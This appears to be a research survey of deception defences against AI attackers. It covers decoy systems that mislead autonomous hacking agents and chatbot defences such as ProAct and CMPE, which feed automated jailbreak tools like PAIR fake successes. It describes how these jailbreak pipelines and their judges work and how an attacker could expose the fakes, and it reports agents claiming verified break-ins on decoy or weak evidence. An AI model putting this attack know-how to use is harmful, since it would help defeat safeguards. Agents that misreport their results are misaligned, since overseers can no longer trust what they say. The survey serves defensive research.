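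Wang and colleagues tested how much the ledger and its surrounding program contribute. The attacker in this test broke into 6 of 15 applications without any defence. It broke into 4 when GPT-6 Luna, a large commercial model, improvised the decoy's responses one at a time, and into 1 when the same model also had the ledger. These are small differences on 15 applications, but the other measures also improved, including the share of the attacker's actions that stayed in the decoy.

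An agent can notice a contradiction in a decoy system and still be deceived by it. Roh and colleagues tested their defence against ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX sometimes became suspicious after a consistency check. In one run, it found that a page returned the same secret every time and reported success even for a connection that should have failed. In another, it found that a leaked administrator password did not work and called it a decoy, but reported a secret key from the same file as genuine. Roh and colleagues did not determine which item ARTEX examined first, so it is unclear whether it had already identified the password as a decoy when it accepted the key.

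### Adapting to the agent

A consistent decoy may still fail to keep an attacker exploring. To train the small model behind AgentSnare, Wang and colleagues simulated attacks in which another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played both attacker and defender. The defender proposed several responses to each request, and the attacker chose its next actions under each one. The simulation kept the response after which the attacker most often continued exploring the decoy. This produced 24,807 responses from 503 simulated attacks, which the small model, with four billion parameters, was trained to imitate. The attacker broke into 3 of the 15 applications when the small model had the ledger but not this training, and into none when it had both.

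Roh and colleagues found less benefit from adaptation. They tested a second version of their defence, which had extra rules for confirming attackers and used a language model to read the confirmed attacker's recent requests and place new bait on the copy. In 51 comparisons with ARTEX, the agent exploited the copy 26 times under the fixed plan and 29 times under the adaptive version. It reported a planted secret as genuine 10 and 17 times, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

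AgentSnare needs more adaptation than the router design because the agent can return to the real application at any time, so AgentSnare has to compete with that application throughout the attack. Once the router has confirmed an attacker, the agent can't leave the copy, so keeping it interested in the bait matters less.

### How often did agents still reach the real target?

The studies tested different attackers on different targets, so their results are not a ranking. Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) describe another experiment in *Perry*. They emulated company networks with fake machines and passwords, and let an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to steal data from one of the networks.

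| System | Sample | Break-ins without decoys | Break-ins with decoys | Counted false claims of success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSnare, Wang and colleagues | 4 models, 15 applications, 3 runs each | 29 of 60 combinations | 0 of 60 | Yes |
| AgentTrap, Wang, Yu and Sun | 8 agents, 2 models each, 3 runs each | 46 of 48 runs | 38 of 48 | No |
| Isolated copy, Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications, 1 run each | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Planted secrets only |
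| Isolated copy, Roh and colleagues | ARTEX, the same 40 applications, 1 run each | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) | Planted secrets only |
| Isolated copy, Roh and colleagues | ARTEX, 20 new applications, 1 run each | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Planted secrets only |
| Perry, Singer and colleagues | 1 model, 10 runs per condition | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | No |

AgentSnare's result is the most striking because the real flaw remained open and agents kept sending some of their requests to it. Wang and colleagues also tested two other honeypots behind the same fake maintenance login. With Cowrie, a widely used honeypot with scripted responses, agents still broke into the real target in 19 of the 60 combinations. With HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model, they did so in 13. Because the login was the same for all three honeypots, the difference came from what agents found after they entered.

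AgentTrap had a much weaker effect, lowering the attack success rate on the real target from 95.8% to 79.2%. Four of the eight agents still reached the real flaw in every run, and 14 of the 16 combinations of agent and model reached it at least once. Six of the eight lost successes came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, which were also the only ones to hand over their API keys. Attacks succeeded in 44 of 48 runs against a fixed fake response and in 43 against a decoy that escalated on a fixed schedule. Almost every agent could exploit the application's single planted flaw when the application was undefended, which probably left the decoy little chance to intervene.

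In the experiments with the isolated copy, attacks often succeeded against the copy instead of the real application. Under the fixed plan, ARTEX exploited the copy in 14 of the 40 original applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router usually confirmed ARTEX as an attacker within about six requests, or less than half a minute. Roh and colleagues did only one run per application, so they cannot say how much the results would vary. They also compared their defence only with no defence, not with a router that blocks the visitors it identifies, so the results do not show that misleading attackers protects the application better than blocking them.

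In the Perry experiments, Singer and colleagues tested three arrangements of decoys, with ten runs against each. The agent stole no data in those 30 runs, but it succeeded in two of ten runs without decoys. The sample is small and the result only suggestive, since both successes would fall among the undefended runs about 6% of the time even if decoys made no difference. The agent's behaviour is stronger evidence that the decoys had an effect, because it spent 88% to 92% of its commands on decoy machines.

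### How often did agents report a false success?

Most of these experiments recorded whether the agent reached the real target, but not what it believed. Wang, Yu and Sun counted stolen API keys, Singer and colleagues counted commands used on decoys, and Vero and colleagues counted requests and the honeypots that agents recognised.

AgentSnare provides the most direct count of false claims. The agents submitted 724 claims that they had completed the task, and 648 of them (89.5%) rested on evidence from the decoy. The other 76 were also wrong, since CVE-Bench's own checks confirmed no break-in in any run. The agents made about four claims per run, so the 89.5% is not the share of runs that ended in a false success.

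The time an agent spent in a decoy did not reliably predict its false claims. GPT-5.4 made 38% of its tool calls on the decoy, the lowest share of the four models, but 96.5% of its claims were based on decoy evidence, the highest share. Cowrie received 16% of all tool calls and accounted for 29% of claims, so an unconvincing decoy can waste some of an agent's time without supplying much of its evidence.

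Roh and colleagues used a narrower measure, checking whether the agent's output reported a planted secret as genuine. ARTEX did so on 30 of 120 tasks, counting both versions of the defence. In 20 of these cases it had no working exploit even on the copy, so the bait alone produced the false success. In another 18 runs, the planted secret appeared in a command's output but not among ARTEX's findings, and in seven of these ARTEX expressed doubt about it. The harness checked for only one secret per run, so it may have missed other false findings.

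The two studies' results for Claude models seem to conflict. In the AgentSnare experiments, 242 of the 263 claims made with Claude Opus 4.6 rested on decoy evidence. In Roh and colleagues' 80 defended runs, Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret. The newer model may be more careful, but the instructions also differed. Roh and colleagues told their attackers, with or without decoys, to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and to verify them. This advice can't fully explain the difference, because ARTEX received it too and still reported planted secrets. The studies also used different measures, and an agent can reject a fake secret but still claim a break-in based on other decoy evidence.

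### Do decoys only delay the attacker?

A common objection to decoys is that they waste an attacker's time but leave the flaw in place, so a persistent attacker will eventually find it. The experiments with scripted attackers in Perry support this for decoys that only sit in the network. Nearly all of the attackers reached their goal. An attack modelled on the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax took 49% longer when the network contained decoys, but an attacker that already knew the network took only about 2.5% longer, because it touched the decoys only after it had stolen all the data.

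Singer and colleagues got different results with defences that restored a machine to a clean state if it had contacted a decoy, which removed the attacker from that machine. With detailed monitoring added, this kind of defence reduced the share of goals one scripted attacker reached in the Equifax-style network from 86% to 3%. The same attacker still reached 60% of its goals in a network modelled on that of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company.

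The router in the isolated-copy design works similarly, because it removes the agent's access to the real application. The alarm that *Optional Traps* describes does this too. In a test on a cloud server, the defence cut off a visitor's access to the real service within about 0.3 seconds of the visitor logging in to a decoy, even though the visitor held a valid key. A legitimate program using the same service completed all of its 100 requests.

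These defences depend on recognising the attacker when it returns. The experiments with the isolated copy gave each attacker its own connection, so the router never had to tell visitors apart. On the open internet, an attacker could change its address and appear to be a new visitor. Automatic responses can also cut off legitimate clients. In another experiment in *Optional Traps*, this happened to a legitimate AI agent that had the correct key in its instructions but chose one that looked leaked.

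AgentSnare is harder to reconcile with the objection, because it does not cut agents off and they still failed in every run. But each run allowed only 200 tool calls, and agents spent half of them on the decoy. Wang and colleagues did not test agents with more calls, so AgentSnare may delay attackers by more than 200 calls without stopping them.

If the defender knows about a flaw, it is better to fix it. The second experiment in *Optional Traps* separated the effect of repairing a flaw from that of adding a decoy, over 60 sessions with a four-billion-parameter model. The agent exported the records in all 20 sessions when a debugging page leaked the real key, in none of 20 when the page was removed, and in none of 20 when the page held a fake key. The decoy therefore prevented no more exports than the repair did, but it let the defence identify the attacker and cut it off in 19 of the 20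 sessions, which the repair alone could not do. The experiment used one simple service and recorded use of the fake key, but did not count how often the agent reported success with it.

Decoys add more when the defender does not know where the flaw is. Roh and colleagues tested this case by withholding the vulnerability from the planning agents. Only 22 of the 39 plans for one set of runs named the vulnerable part of the application, even though the planning model may have been trained on descriptions of some of these published flaws. Six of the plans that missed the flaw were for applications that ARTEX had broken into without a defence. The router still caught ARTEX each time, because ARTEX touched a decoy or attacked another predicted weak point first. In one case, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a nonexistent address before opening a decoy. An agent that had gone straight to the flaw would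 have reached the real application.

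## What do security-testing agents do when the target alters the evidence?

An agent can ignore a decoy beside a real flaw, but it can't ignore the response to its own attack. Chen and colleagues tested what agents do when that response is false. In their benchmark, ATOBench, an agent attacks a real flaw in a working application, and a program between the agent and the application rewrites the response after the attack succeeds. All three alterations they tested produce concealed success, in which the response hides a flaw the agent has just exploited. None produces false success, in which a failed attack appears to have worked.

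### Rewriting the response after the attack has worked

The target was OWASP Juice Shop, an online shop built with deliberate security flaws for training. Each agent received only the address of a proxy, a program that passes requests to the shop and responses back. The proxy forwarded every request unchanged, and the shop executed it. The proxy then followed a fixed rule, the same for every attacking model, that set which responses to alter, what to change in them and how many times. Before collecting any data, Chen and colleagues confirmed for each alteration that the shop was still vulnerable and that the agent could still find valid evidence another way.

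| Flaw | What the shop returned | What the agent saw | Responses altered | Route left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in the login page and product search | A working login token, or data from the database | A notice of a wrong email or password, or an empty list of results | Every response to a recognised attack | The same attack in a character encoding that the proxy did not recognise but the shop decoded |
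| One customer can read another's basket | The other customer's basket | An empty basket labelled as the agent's own | The first two | Asking for the same basket a third time |
| The login token contains a scrambled copy of the user's password | A token with the scrambled password | A working token without it | The first one | Logging in again |

Every altered run had a matching run with the same model, instructions, tools and limits, in which the proxy logged the responses without changing them. Chen and colleagues ran 15 of these pairs for each of five models on each of the three flaws, a total of 225 pairs, or 450 runs. They rebuilt the shop and started a fresh agent before every run, so nothing an agent learned in one run could affect the next.

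The unaltered runs are necessary because agents often fail even without deception. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks by four models on one unchanging system. SQL injection worked in 44% to 92% of runs, depending on the model. Some runs failed because the AI companies' servers returned overload errors and cut them short. In 31 of the 32 runs with such errors, the agent exploited nothing. Without a control group, researchers might have credited those failures to the defense.

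Small samples can mislead even with a control group. In the first experiment in *Optional Traps*, the agent exported the records in every session except the only one without decoys. In that session, it found the real key but kept trying the wrong addresses until it ran out of time. A comparison based on that one session would suggest that the decoys helped the attacker.

### What counted as verifying a flaw

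The main measure in ATOBench is grounded verification. The run must contain real evidence of the flaw, the final report must present the flaw as verified, and the record of the run must support that statement. A run therefore fails if its report names a real flaw based on a misread response, or if it found the evidence but left it out of the report.

A program checked the first condition from the logs. For the other two, two language-model judges read each report without knowing which model wrote it or whether the proxy had altered anything. They agreed on 416 of the 450 reports, and a third judge settled the rest. A human security expert then audited all 450 without seeing the judges' decisions, and the final labels came from the reconciled human record. All three judges ran on GLM-5.2, which was also one of the five models under test. With only one expert, we can't tell how often a second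 would have disagreed. Neither limitation affects the finding that none of the altered database runs contained proof, because that comes from the logs alone.

An agent could score low on grounded verification while following its instructions. The agents were warned that the target might be deceptive, and were told to treat every response as untrusted and to call a flaw verified only with concrete evidence. An agent that saw all its attacks fail and listed the flaw as only suspected scored the same as one that never looked for it. A drop in grounded verification therefore shows how much proof the alteration removed, and only indirectly how easily the agents were fooled.

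### How often did agents still prove the flaw?

The table gives the number of runs, out of 15, in which each model reached grounded verification, first without the alteration and then with it.

| Model | Other customer's basket | Leaked password in token | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 → 8 | 15 → 13 | 9 → 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 → 4 | 9 → 10 | 7 → 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 → 4 | 11 → 3 | 9 → 0 |
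| Kimi-K2.6 | 9 → 8 | 13 → 10 | 4 → 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 10 → 6 | 15 → 8 | 4 → 0 |
| All, as a share of 75 | 45.3% → 40.0% | 84.0% → 58.7% | 44.0% → 0% |

The fall in the basket case is four runs out of 75, which could easily be chance. The loss in the token case is clearer, and most of it comes from GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max. In the database case, no model proved the flaw in any altered run.

Chen and colleagues separately analyzed the pairs in which the agent had verified the flaw in the unaltered run and encountered the alteration in the altered run. Among those with a known outcome, the agent still verified the flaw in the altered run in 13 of 21 basket pairs (62%), 38 of 48 token pairs (79%) and none of 22 database pairs.

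The two runs in a pair are independent, so an agent that succeeds in one may fail in the other even without an alteration. To get a baseline, we can compare unaltered runs by the same model. When one succeeded, another also succeeded about 50% of the time for the basket, 86% for the token and 45% for the database. Against this baseline, the basket alteration did no visible lasting harm. The token alteration did some, and possibly more than its figure shows, because nine further pairs had no usable outcome and the figure would drop to 67% if all nine were losses. For the database, we would expect about 10 successes among the 22 pairs without the alteration, so the alteration clearly caused the collapse.

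Chen and colleagues chose the flaws to represent different kinds of evidence: a direct proof in a single response, a relation between a customer and a basket, and an artefact that the agent can keep and inspect. They conclude that verification fails at a different stage for each kind. But the alterations also differed in how long they lasted. The proxy changed one token and two baskets, after which repeating the request returned the true response. It changed every response to a recognised database attack for the whole run, on both vulnerable pages, the login page and the product search. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of evidence from the effect of how long the alteration lasted, and duration alone could explain why the database result was so much worse.

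### More activity without more proof

Agents in the database case took more actions after the alteration. Counting from the first affected response, the altered run contained a median of 14 more actions than its partner, nine of them repeats of something the agent had already tried. The altered run was longer in 64 of the 75 pairs. The agents also switched more often between pages and between types of attack. In the basket and token cases, the median difference in length was only one or two actions.

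This extra work included a change of strategy in only 19 of the 75 altered runs. In those runs, the agent tried a different family of attack, the other vulnerable page or an independent cross-check, but it never recovered any proof. Repeating a request on the same page did not count as a change of strategy. Judged only by its number of requests, the agent would have seemed persistent, but it ended with no more evidence than it had at its first altered response.

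In one unaltered run, Qwen3.7-Max's login attack returned an administrator's token. The agent later extracted email addresses and scrambled passwords through the product search, which was independent confirmation, and it finished after 63 actions with a supported finding. In the paired altered run, the product search returned an empty list to every attack. The agent kept changing the syntax, apparently assuming that only the syntax was wrong, then tried the login page and was told the password was wrong. After 85 actions it reported a verified SQL injection. Its evidence was a search with a wildcard, a character that matches any text and would return a long list of products even on a secure site.

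The shop had a SQL injection flaw, so a grader who compared the report with a list of known flaws could have marked this finding correct. The case also shows that concealing a success can lead to an unsupported claim. The proxy hid the proof and gave no indication that an attack had worked, and the agent relied on weaker evidence instead.

Extra time did not help in a separate trial, in which Chen and colleagues gave Kimi-K2.6 twice as long on 18 pairs of database runs. It reported a verified SQL injection in 16 of the unaltered runs and in none of the altered ones, although four of the altered reports were too ambiguous to classify. The trial tested only one model and did not raise the limit on tool calls. A longer search would help mainly if it led the agent to the encoding that the proxy missed. The agents did not know this gap existed, and a defender who learned of it could close it.

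### How agents recovered

In the basket case, the altered response contradicted the request. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max asked for basket 7 and received basket 6, its own. The agent at first called this a critical finding, then reread the response, noticed that the data were the same as before, and considered that it might be looking at a protection mechanism. It then asked for basket 1, which belonged to a third customer, and obtained real proof because the proxy did not alter that basket. Across all 75 altered basket runs, the agent made a relevant follow-up in 39 and recovered real evidence in 25 of those.

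In the token case, agents often recovered without noticing anything wrong. An agent might log in again for some other reason and receive a new token that contained the scrambled password. Of the 45 altered runs in which an agent obtained a revealing token, 44 ended in a supported report. Agents that decoded the first token and never examined another missed the flaw.

Both kinds of recovery depended on a response that the proxy had not altered. This fits Everitt and colleagues' result that an agent can learn the true value of a corrupted state only through reports from elsewhere. In the basket and token cases, the agent got such reports by continuing what it was already doing, but in the database case it would have had to guess how the proxy recognised an attack.

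### Which lessons carry over to false success?

The most general lesson is that agents base their conclusions on the target's responses, even after a warning. In the database runs, the shop had executed the attack and the flaw was open, but no agent found a way to establish this without a response that showed it. A target that can hide a real success by altering its responses could fake one the same way. The finding about activity should also apply to faked successes, because a hundred more requests to a server that consistently falsifies its responses add no evidence, whether it is hiding a success or faking one.

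These numbers do not carry over to forged successes. The 14 extra actions reflect agents' persistence after an apparent failure, but a forged success might well make runs shorter, because an agent that sees its criterion met has a reason to stop. The recovery rates are also likely to be too high for forged successes. An agent whose attack seems to have failed will naturally try again and may reach an unaltered response by accident, whereas an agent with a convincing token would have to doubt its apparent success. The basket and token alterations also wore off, while a decoy such as AgentSnare keeps a record of everything it has sent the agent and gives the same false response each time.

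The two errors also affect a client differently. ATOBench measures real flaws that are missing from the report, which is a poor guide to what share of the reported flaws are real. An agent that refused to claim anything it had not seen proved could leave out many real flaws and still be right about most of those it reported. The agents' instructions encouraged this caution.

Even for concealed success, the results come from only three flaws in one application, Juice Shop. The agents were limited to 40 tool calls in the database and token runs and 70 in the basket runs. Juice Shop is a popular training target with public solutions, so the models may have known that its login page is vulnerable and persisted longer than they would on an unfamiliar site.

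### Invented signs of success with a matched control

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest counterpart for invented successes. The researchers built 11 capture-the-flag challenges on small websites, in which the agent has to recover a hidden string called a flag. They compared runs on the clean site with runs on the same site after adding a single trap to its pages, keeping the flaw, the solution and the real flag the same. Six models recovered 41% of the flags in the clean challenges. The researchers then ran 3,061 trials with traps, nearly all of them on three self-hosted models, and reported results for the five challenges that the models solved most often.

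The 14 traps fell into five groups. Three traps used false validation, which makes a wrong result look confirmed, for example by showing a made-up flag as a sample of the correct format. Traps in the other four groups redirected the agent to a fake goal, made a misleading hint look authoritative, advertised tempting files or pages, or created pointless work. The agents received no warning about the traps.

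False validation slowed agents down more than it stopped them from capturing flags. On one challenge, Gemma-4 31B still succeeded in all five runs after a misleading error page appeared, but it needed 39 more turns on a task that normally took about 10. On another challenge with the same trap, DeepSeek-V4 Flash's successes fell from five in five runs to two. Traps that redirected the agent or advertised bait did the most damage. They reduced the successes of GPT-OSS 120B, the weakest of the three models, by roughly half to two thirds. Individual comparisons are weak evidence because there were only five runs per combination and no significance tests, but effort rose for every model.

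These results can't show how often an agent would accept an invented success, because every agent had access to a trusted flag checker. It could submit a candidate flag, learn that it was wrong, and continue. That probably explains why false validation made runs longer, even though a convincing fake should give the agent a reason to stop. Golinelli and colleagues point out that the checker prevents a fake flag from being scored as a success, but the agent has still wasted effort on it. A tester working on someone else's site usually has no such checker.

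In the same experiment, requesting a decoy page seemed to matter less than what the agent did next. DeepSeek-V4 Flash requested one in 57% of its trapped runs, more often than the other two models, but recovered the flag about as often in those runs (87%) as in the rest (85%). GPT-OSS 120B recovered the flag in 28% of the runs in which it requested a decoy page and 65% of the others. It typically spent about 14 steps on decoy pages, compared with about four for the other models. Some of the gap in its recovery rates may arise because an agent that is already stuck has more reason to try a decoy.

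Roh and colleagues come closer to measuring belief because they recorded whether ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine. But only the defended runs contained planted secrets, so the undefended runs provide a comparison for how often ARTEX broke in, but not for its false reports. The defended and undefended runs were also less cleanly separated than the paired runs in ATOBench, because a single copy of ARTEX carried out all the attacks and kept a database of its findings. In 147 of 176 runs, its tools returned records from other tasks, and in 22 runs these came from an earlier attack on the same flaw. The defended runs also had a 25% longer time limit, partly offset by deliberate delays in the decoy's responses. The fall in real break-ins remained significant after Roh and colleagues removed the tasks where ARTEX had seen records of the same flaw.

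Neither study tests the exact reverse of ATOBench's alteration, which would make the response to a failed attack look like a success and leave the agent to decide what to report. But ARTEX's reports suggest that an agent may notice a fake and still include it in its findings. In ten reports, ARTEX called some item a decoy or a trap, and in five of those it still presented a planted value as genuine. In another run, it sent control requests to a suspicious page and found that the page returned the same block of credentials whenever a request resembled a common attack. ARTEX concluded that the page was probably a decoy or a debugging leak, but still listed the secret as a sensitive exposure.

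## How can a chatbot make an automated attacker believe it has succeeded?

A chatbot under automated attack can often end the attack with one convincing response, whereas a decoy server has to keep a whole invented system consistent. In PAIR, a widely used program for automated jailbreaking, a judge model rates each of the chatbot's responses from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant response) to 10 (a full answer to the forbidden request). If the rating is high enough, the program stops and reports a jailbreak. Otherwise its attacker model rewrites the prompt and tries again.

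The chatbot writes the text that the judge reads, though it has no access to the judge itself. The judge usually can't test whether instructions would work, so it relies on signs such as a cooperative tone, plenty of detail and a match with the topic, all of which a harmless response can have.

### What a refusal gives away

Zhao and colleagues studied 100 PAIR attacks on a chatbot behind an input filter, which screens prompts before the chatbot sees them. The filter stopped 88% of the first prompts. By the third prompt, 36% of the attacks had got through the filter, by the fourth 80%, and by the fifth all of them. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that refusals help the attacker.

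These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The sample included only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the total had to reach 100%. The experiment also did not compare these attacks with an attacker that kept sending new prompts without learning from the refusals. It shows that persistent attackers get through, but not how much the refusals helped them.

Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the effect of fake successes from the effect of detection. They ran X-Teaming, an attack that works over a whole conversation, on 3,817 forbidden requests to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The attack succeeded on 88.7% of the requests with no added defence, 86.6% with only a detector of malicious intent, and 29.7% when the defence also sent back fake successes.

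### ProAct: revising a fake until a judge accepts it

The defence in that experiment was ProAct, which Zhao and colleagues first published in 2025 and revised in February 2026. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the chatbot's response and decides whether it is a refusal. If it isn't, the response goes to the user unchanged.
2. If it is, a second model receives a summary of the request's topic and writes a response that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful. It never sees the request itself, which lowers the risk that it will answer it.
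3. A stand-in for the attacker's judge rates the fake and explains its rating. If it finds the fake harmless, the second model uses the explanation to write a better one. This repeats until the stand-in accepts a fake or the budget runs out, and then the user gets the latest version.

Many of the fakes are strings of symbols presented as an encoded version of the forbidden instructions. In the 2025 version of the paper, which compared several kinds of fake, the stand-in judge accepted 73% to 84% of them when the model writing them had to use a particular code, and 91% when it could choose its own approach. The quality of the writer mattered more than that of the stand-in. Replacing a very small model with GPT-5 as the writer cut the attack success rate from 35% to 19%, while the same replacement for the stand-in cut it only from 20% to 17%.

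The main experiment tested four attacks on six chatbots, using requests from four standard collections, which makes 24 combinations of chatbot and collection for each attack. PAIR, TAP and DAGR try to break the chatbot with a single message. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results.

| Attack | Average success rate without ProAct | Average with ProAct | Highest with ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
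| PAIR | 34% | 0.6% | 4% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% | 21% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% | 46% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% | 80% |

On HarmBench, one of the four collections, PAIR's success rate against the small model Qwen-7B fell from 57% to 3%. The paper's headline reduction of up to 94 percentage points comes from TAP against the same model on another collection. X-Teaming was much harder to stop. Its success rate against Llama-8B fell only from 95% to 74% on AIR-Bench, a collection based on regulations and company policies.

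One likely reason is that ProAct acts only when the chatbot refuses. If an attacker has talked the chatbot into complying over a long conversation, ProAct has no refusal to replace. A filter on the chatbot's output can catch some of these cases. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target, such a filter alone cut X-Teaming's success rate from 77–98% to 8–26%, depending on the collection, and adding ProAct cut it to 0–2%. DAGR still succeeded at least 30% of the time against the filter and ProAct together.

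### Did the fooled judges count as successful attacks?

When a fake success works, the attacking program reports a jailbreak, so a researcher who relies on that report will record the defence's best result as a failure. Zhao and colleagues write that they based their success rates on the attacking programs' reports. Taken literally, this would count each time ProAct fooled a judge as a failure of the defence.

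They must have removed the fake successes from the attack success rates, because elsewhere they count a fooled judge as a successful defence. On AIR-Bench, fooled judges accounted for 73% to 95% of the successful defences against PAIR, TAP and X-Teaming, and for 29% to 56% against DAGR. The paper doesn't explain how the fakes were removed. The simplest way would be to discard any reported success that rested on a response written by ProAct, since the defender knows which responses it wrote. But this would leave the judges' ordinary mistakes in the figures, both with and without the defence.

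The main experiment also used GPT-4.1-mini as the attacker, the attacker's judge and the model behind ProAct, so a fake that fooled the stand-in judge had already fooled a judge similar to the real one. To check whether stronger judges would notice, Zhao and colleagues had a different judging program score 100 fakes from 1 (no compliance) to 5 (full, detailed compliance). The average was 4.80 with GPT-4.1-mini and 4.52 with GPT-5, so the fakes were not specific to one model, although both models come from the same company.

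### CMPE: counting the real successes separately

Soosahabi and Namsani, whose probability model compares refusal with misdirection, also built a defence called Contextual Misdirection via Progressive Engagement (CMPE) and checked the attackers' claims more carefully. CMPE opens with one or two cooperative-sounding sentences. It then shuffles the words of the request, has a small model expand them into about 200 words of coherent but useless text, and ends with a question to the user. Unlike ProAct, it does not revise the response against a stand-in judge.

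Responses that included the closing question received noticeably higher scores from one judge. Soosahabi and Namsani also tried the shortcut of asking a model whose refusals had been suppressed to write misleading answers. Judges gave these answers lower scores, and some of the high-scoring ones contained real harmful material. A defence that invents forbidden-looking text can produce real harmful material, so both methods withhold the original request from the writing model for at least part of the process.

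The full test used PAIR and two other attacks, each on 50 forbidden goals. GPTFuzz varies prompt templates, much as a software tester varies inputs to make a program crash, and AutoDAN-Turbo discovers jailbreaking strategies and reuses them. The targets were Vicuna, an older open chatbot, and a version of Llama 3 altered to suppress refusals. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier checked every response, and the system replaced those it flagged with either a refusal or a CMPE response.

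Soosahabi and Namsani then set aside the claimed successes that were based on a CMPE response, after confirming that the response was harmless. Two other language models classified the rest, and a person decided the cases where they disagreed.

| Attack and target | Claimed successes with refusals | Real | Claimed successes with CMPE | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna | 8 of 50 | 5 | 43 of 50 | 0 |
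| PAIR, altered Llama 3 | 12 | 5 | 47 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz, altered Llama 3 | 22 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, altered Llama 3 | 13 | 8 | 26 | 0 |
| All | 84 of 300 | 41 | 217 of 300 | 1 |

About half of the attackers' claimed successes were real when the chatbot used refusals, compared with one in 217 when it used CMPE. Some rows are too small to be strong evidence, such as the fall from three successes to none for AutoDAN-Turbo against Vicuna, but the overall fall from 41 to 1 is far too large to be chance.

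The attacks by PAIR and GPTFuzz also ended much earlier. GPTFuzz stopped after six or seven rounds on average instead of 34 to 38, because it had accepted a fake as a success. AutoDAN-Turbo, by contrast, seldom accepted a fake against Vicuna and usually ran until its budget was gone. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that the fakes still distorted the scores it used to choose its next strategy. That would fit the result, but the experiment can't confirm it because there were only three real successes to prevent.

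Other designs try to keep an attacker talking instead of making it stop. *HoneyRoute* (2026) proposes sending suspected attackers to a separate honeypot model at the gateway to a chatbot service, so that the operator can study them. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating agents to deceive jailbreakers.

### Training a model to fail with useless answers

ProAct and CMPE can't help when neither the chatbot nor a classifier notices the attack. *Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by training the model itself. According to the paper, when a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards, the model is more likely to produce a correct harmful answer than a useless one. The training is meant to reverse that preference.

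One defense trains the chatbot on 5,000 answers that most current judges flag as harmful but that are misleading or nonsensical. One of these answers reads like a confident how-to guide, but no reader could carry out its steps. Four automated judges called it harmful, while a human did not. The training data also includes truly harmful answers, and an added term in the training objective rewards the model for giving the useless answer a higher probability than the harmful one. This term is used together with existing safety training, so the model should still refuse when it can, and the preference matters only when refusal fails.

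Pandey and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen 3 8B, attacks succeeded slightly less often according to the judges, and a smaller share produced usable material. Human annotators also found the remaining answers less actionable and often nonsensical. According to *Training with Honeypots*, performance on ordinary tasks did not get worse.

This training also makes attack success rate, the usual measure of safety, less informative. The model could have the same rate as before while doing much less harm, so Pandey and colleagues measure how usable the answers are as well as how often the judges flag them.

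### Can the attacker use a better judge?

Of the judges in the CMPE experiments, Llama Guard 3 was the easiest to fool and a classifier trained for HarmBench was the hardest. An attacker could switch to the HarmBench classifier or combine the verdicts of several judges. When Soosahabi and Namsani combined six judges, a lenient voting rule accepted 71% of fakes and missed 3% of harmful answers, while the strictest rule accepted 8% of fakes and missed 18% of harmful answers.

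They argue that a strict judge would miss more in practice, because their harmful test answers were plain and easy to recognise. But at the rates they measured, a strict judge helps the attacker. Suppose that every prompt would work on the undefended chatbot, the defence misses 5% of harmful answers, and the attacker checks five candidates by a reliable method. By their formula, the strictest rule then raises the cap on the attacker's success from 29% to 88%.

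They also tested a version of PAIR adapted to the defence. Its judge was instructed to give low ratings to answers that seem cooperative but contain nothing usable. Whenever the judge rated a response as a success, the program sent the same prompt three times and counted it as a jailbreak only if at least two of the responses passed.

Against CMPE on Vicuna, this version claimed 37 successes, compared with 43 for ordinary PAIR, but 35 of the 37 were fakes. Asking three times helped little because a defence that recognises the prompt can write a convincing fake each time, so the three responses were not independent evidence. The other two successes were real, whereas ordinary PAIR had none. The same program had five real successes when the defence refused, but with 50 goals, the difference between five and two could easily be chance. The test shows that a warning and repeated scoring don't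 stop the false claims, but it does not establish that misdirection protects the chatbot better than refusal once the attacker expects it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) argues that researchers should evaluate defences against attackers who adapt to them. The modified PAIR is a modest step in this direction, since it changed only the scoring. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker that knew about ProAct.

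### Trying the answer out

An attacker who can use the answer doesn't need a better judge to spot a fake. If the forbidden request was for a working program, the attacker can run the program. If the answer appears to be encoded, the attacker can try to decode it, which would expose many of ProAct's fakes in less than a second.

Soosahabi and Namsani argue that harmful behaviour by an AI system takes so many forms that attackers often need a model to recognise it. Their probability model leaves out attackers who have an easy way to check their results. The argument seems right for advice that takes a laboratory or a willing victim to test, but much less so for software. The defence also works better against an attacker without expertise, who may be unable to tell a useless procedure from a real one even after reading it. An expert could often tell at a glance, but would still need time to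 read thousands of candidates.

### What happens to an honest user after a false alarm?

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot at what dose a common drug becomes dangerous, and the chatbot misclassifies the question as a request for help poisoning someone. A refusal would annoy the pharmacist, who would still know to look elsewhere, but a fake success looks like an answer, and the pharmacist might act on it.

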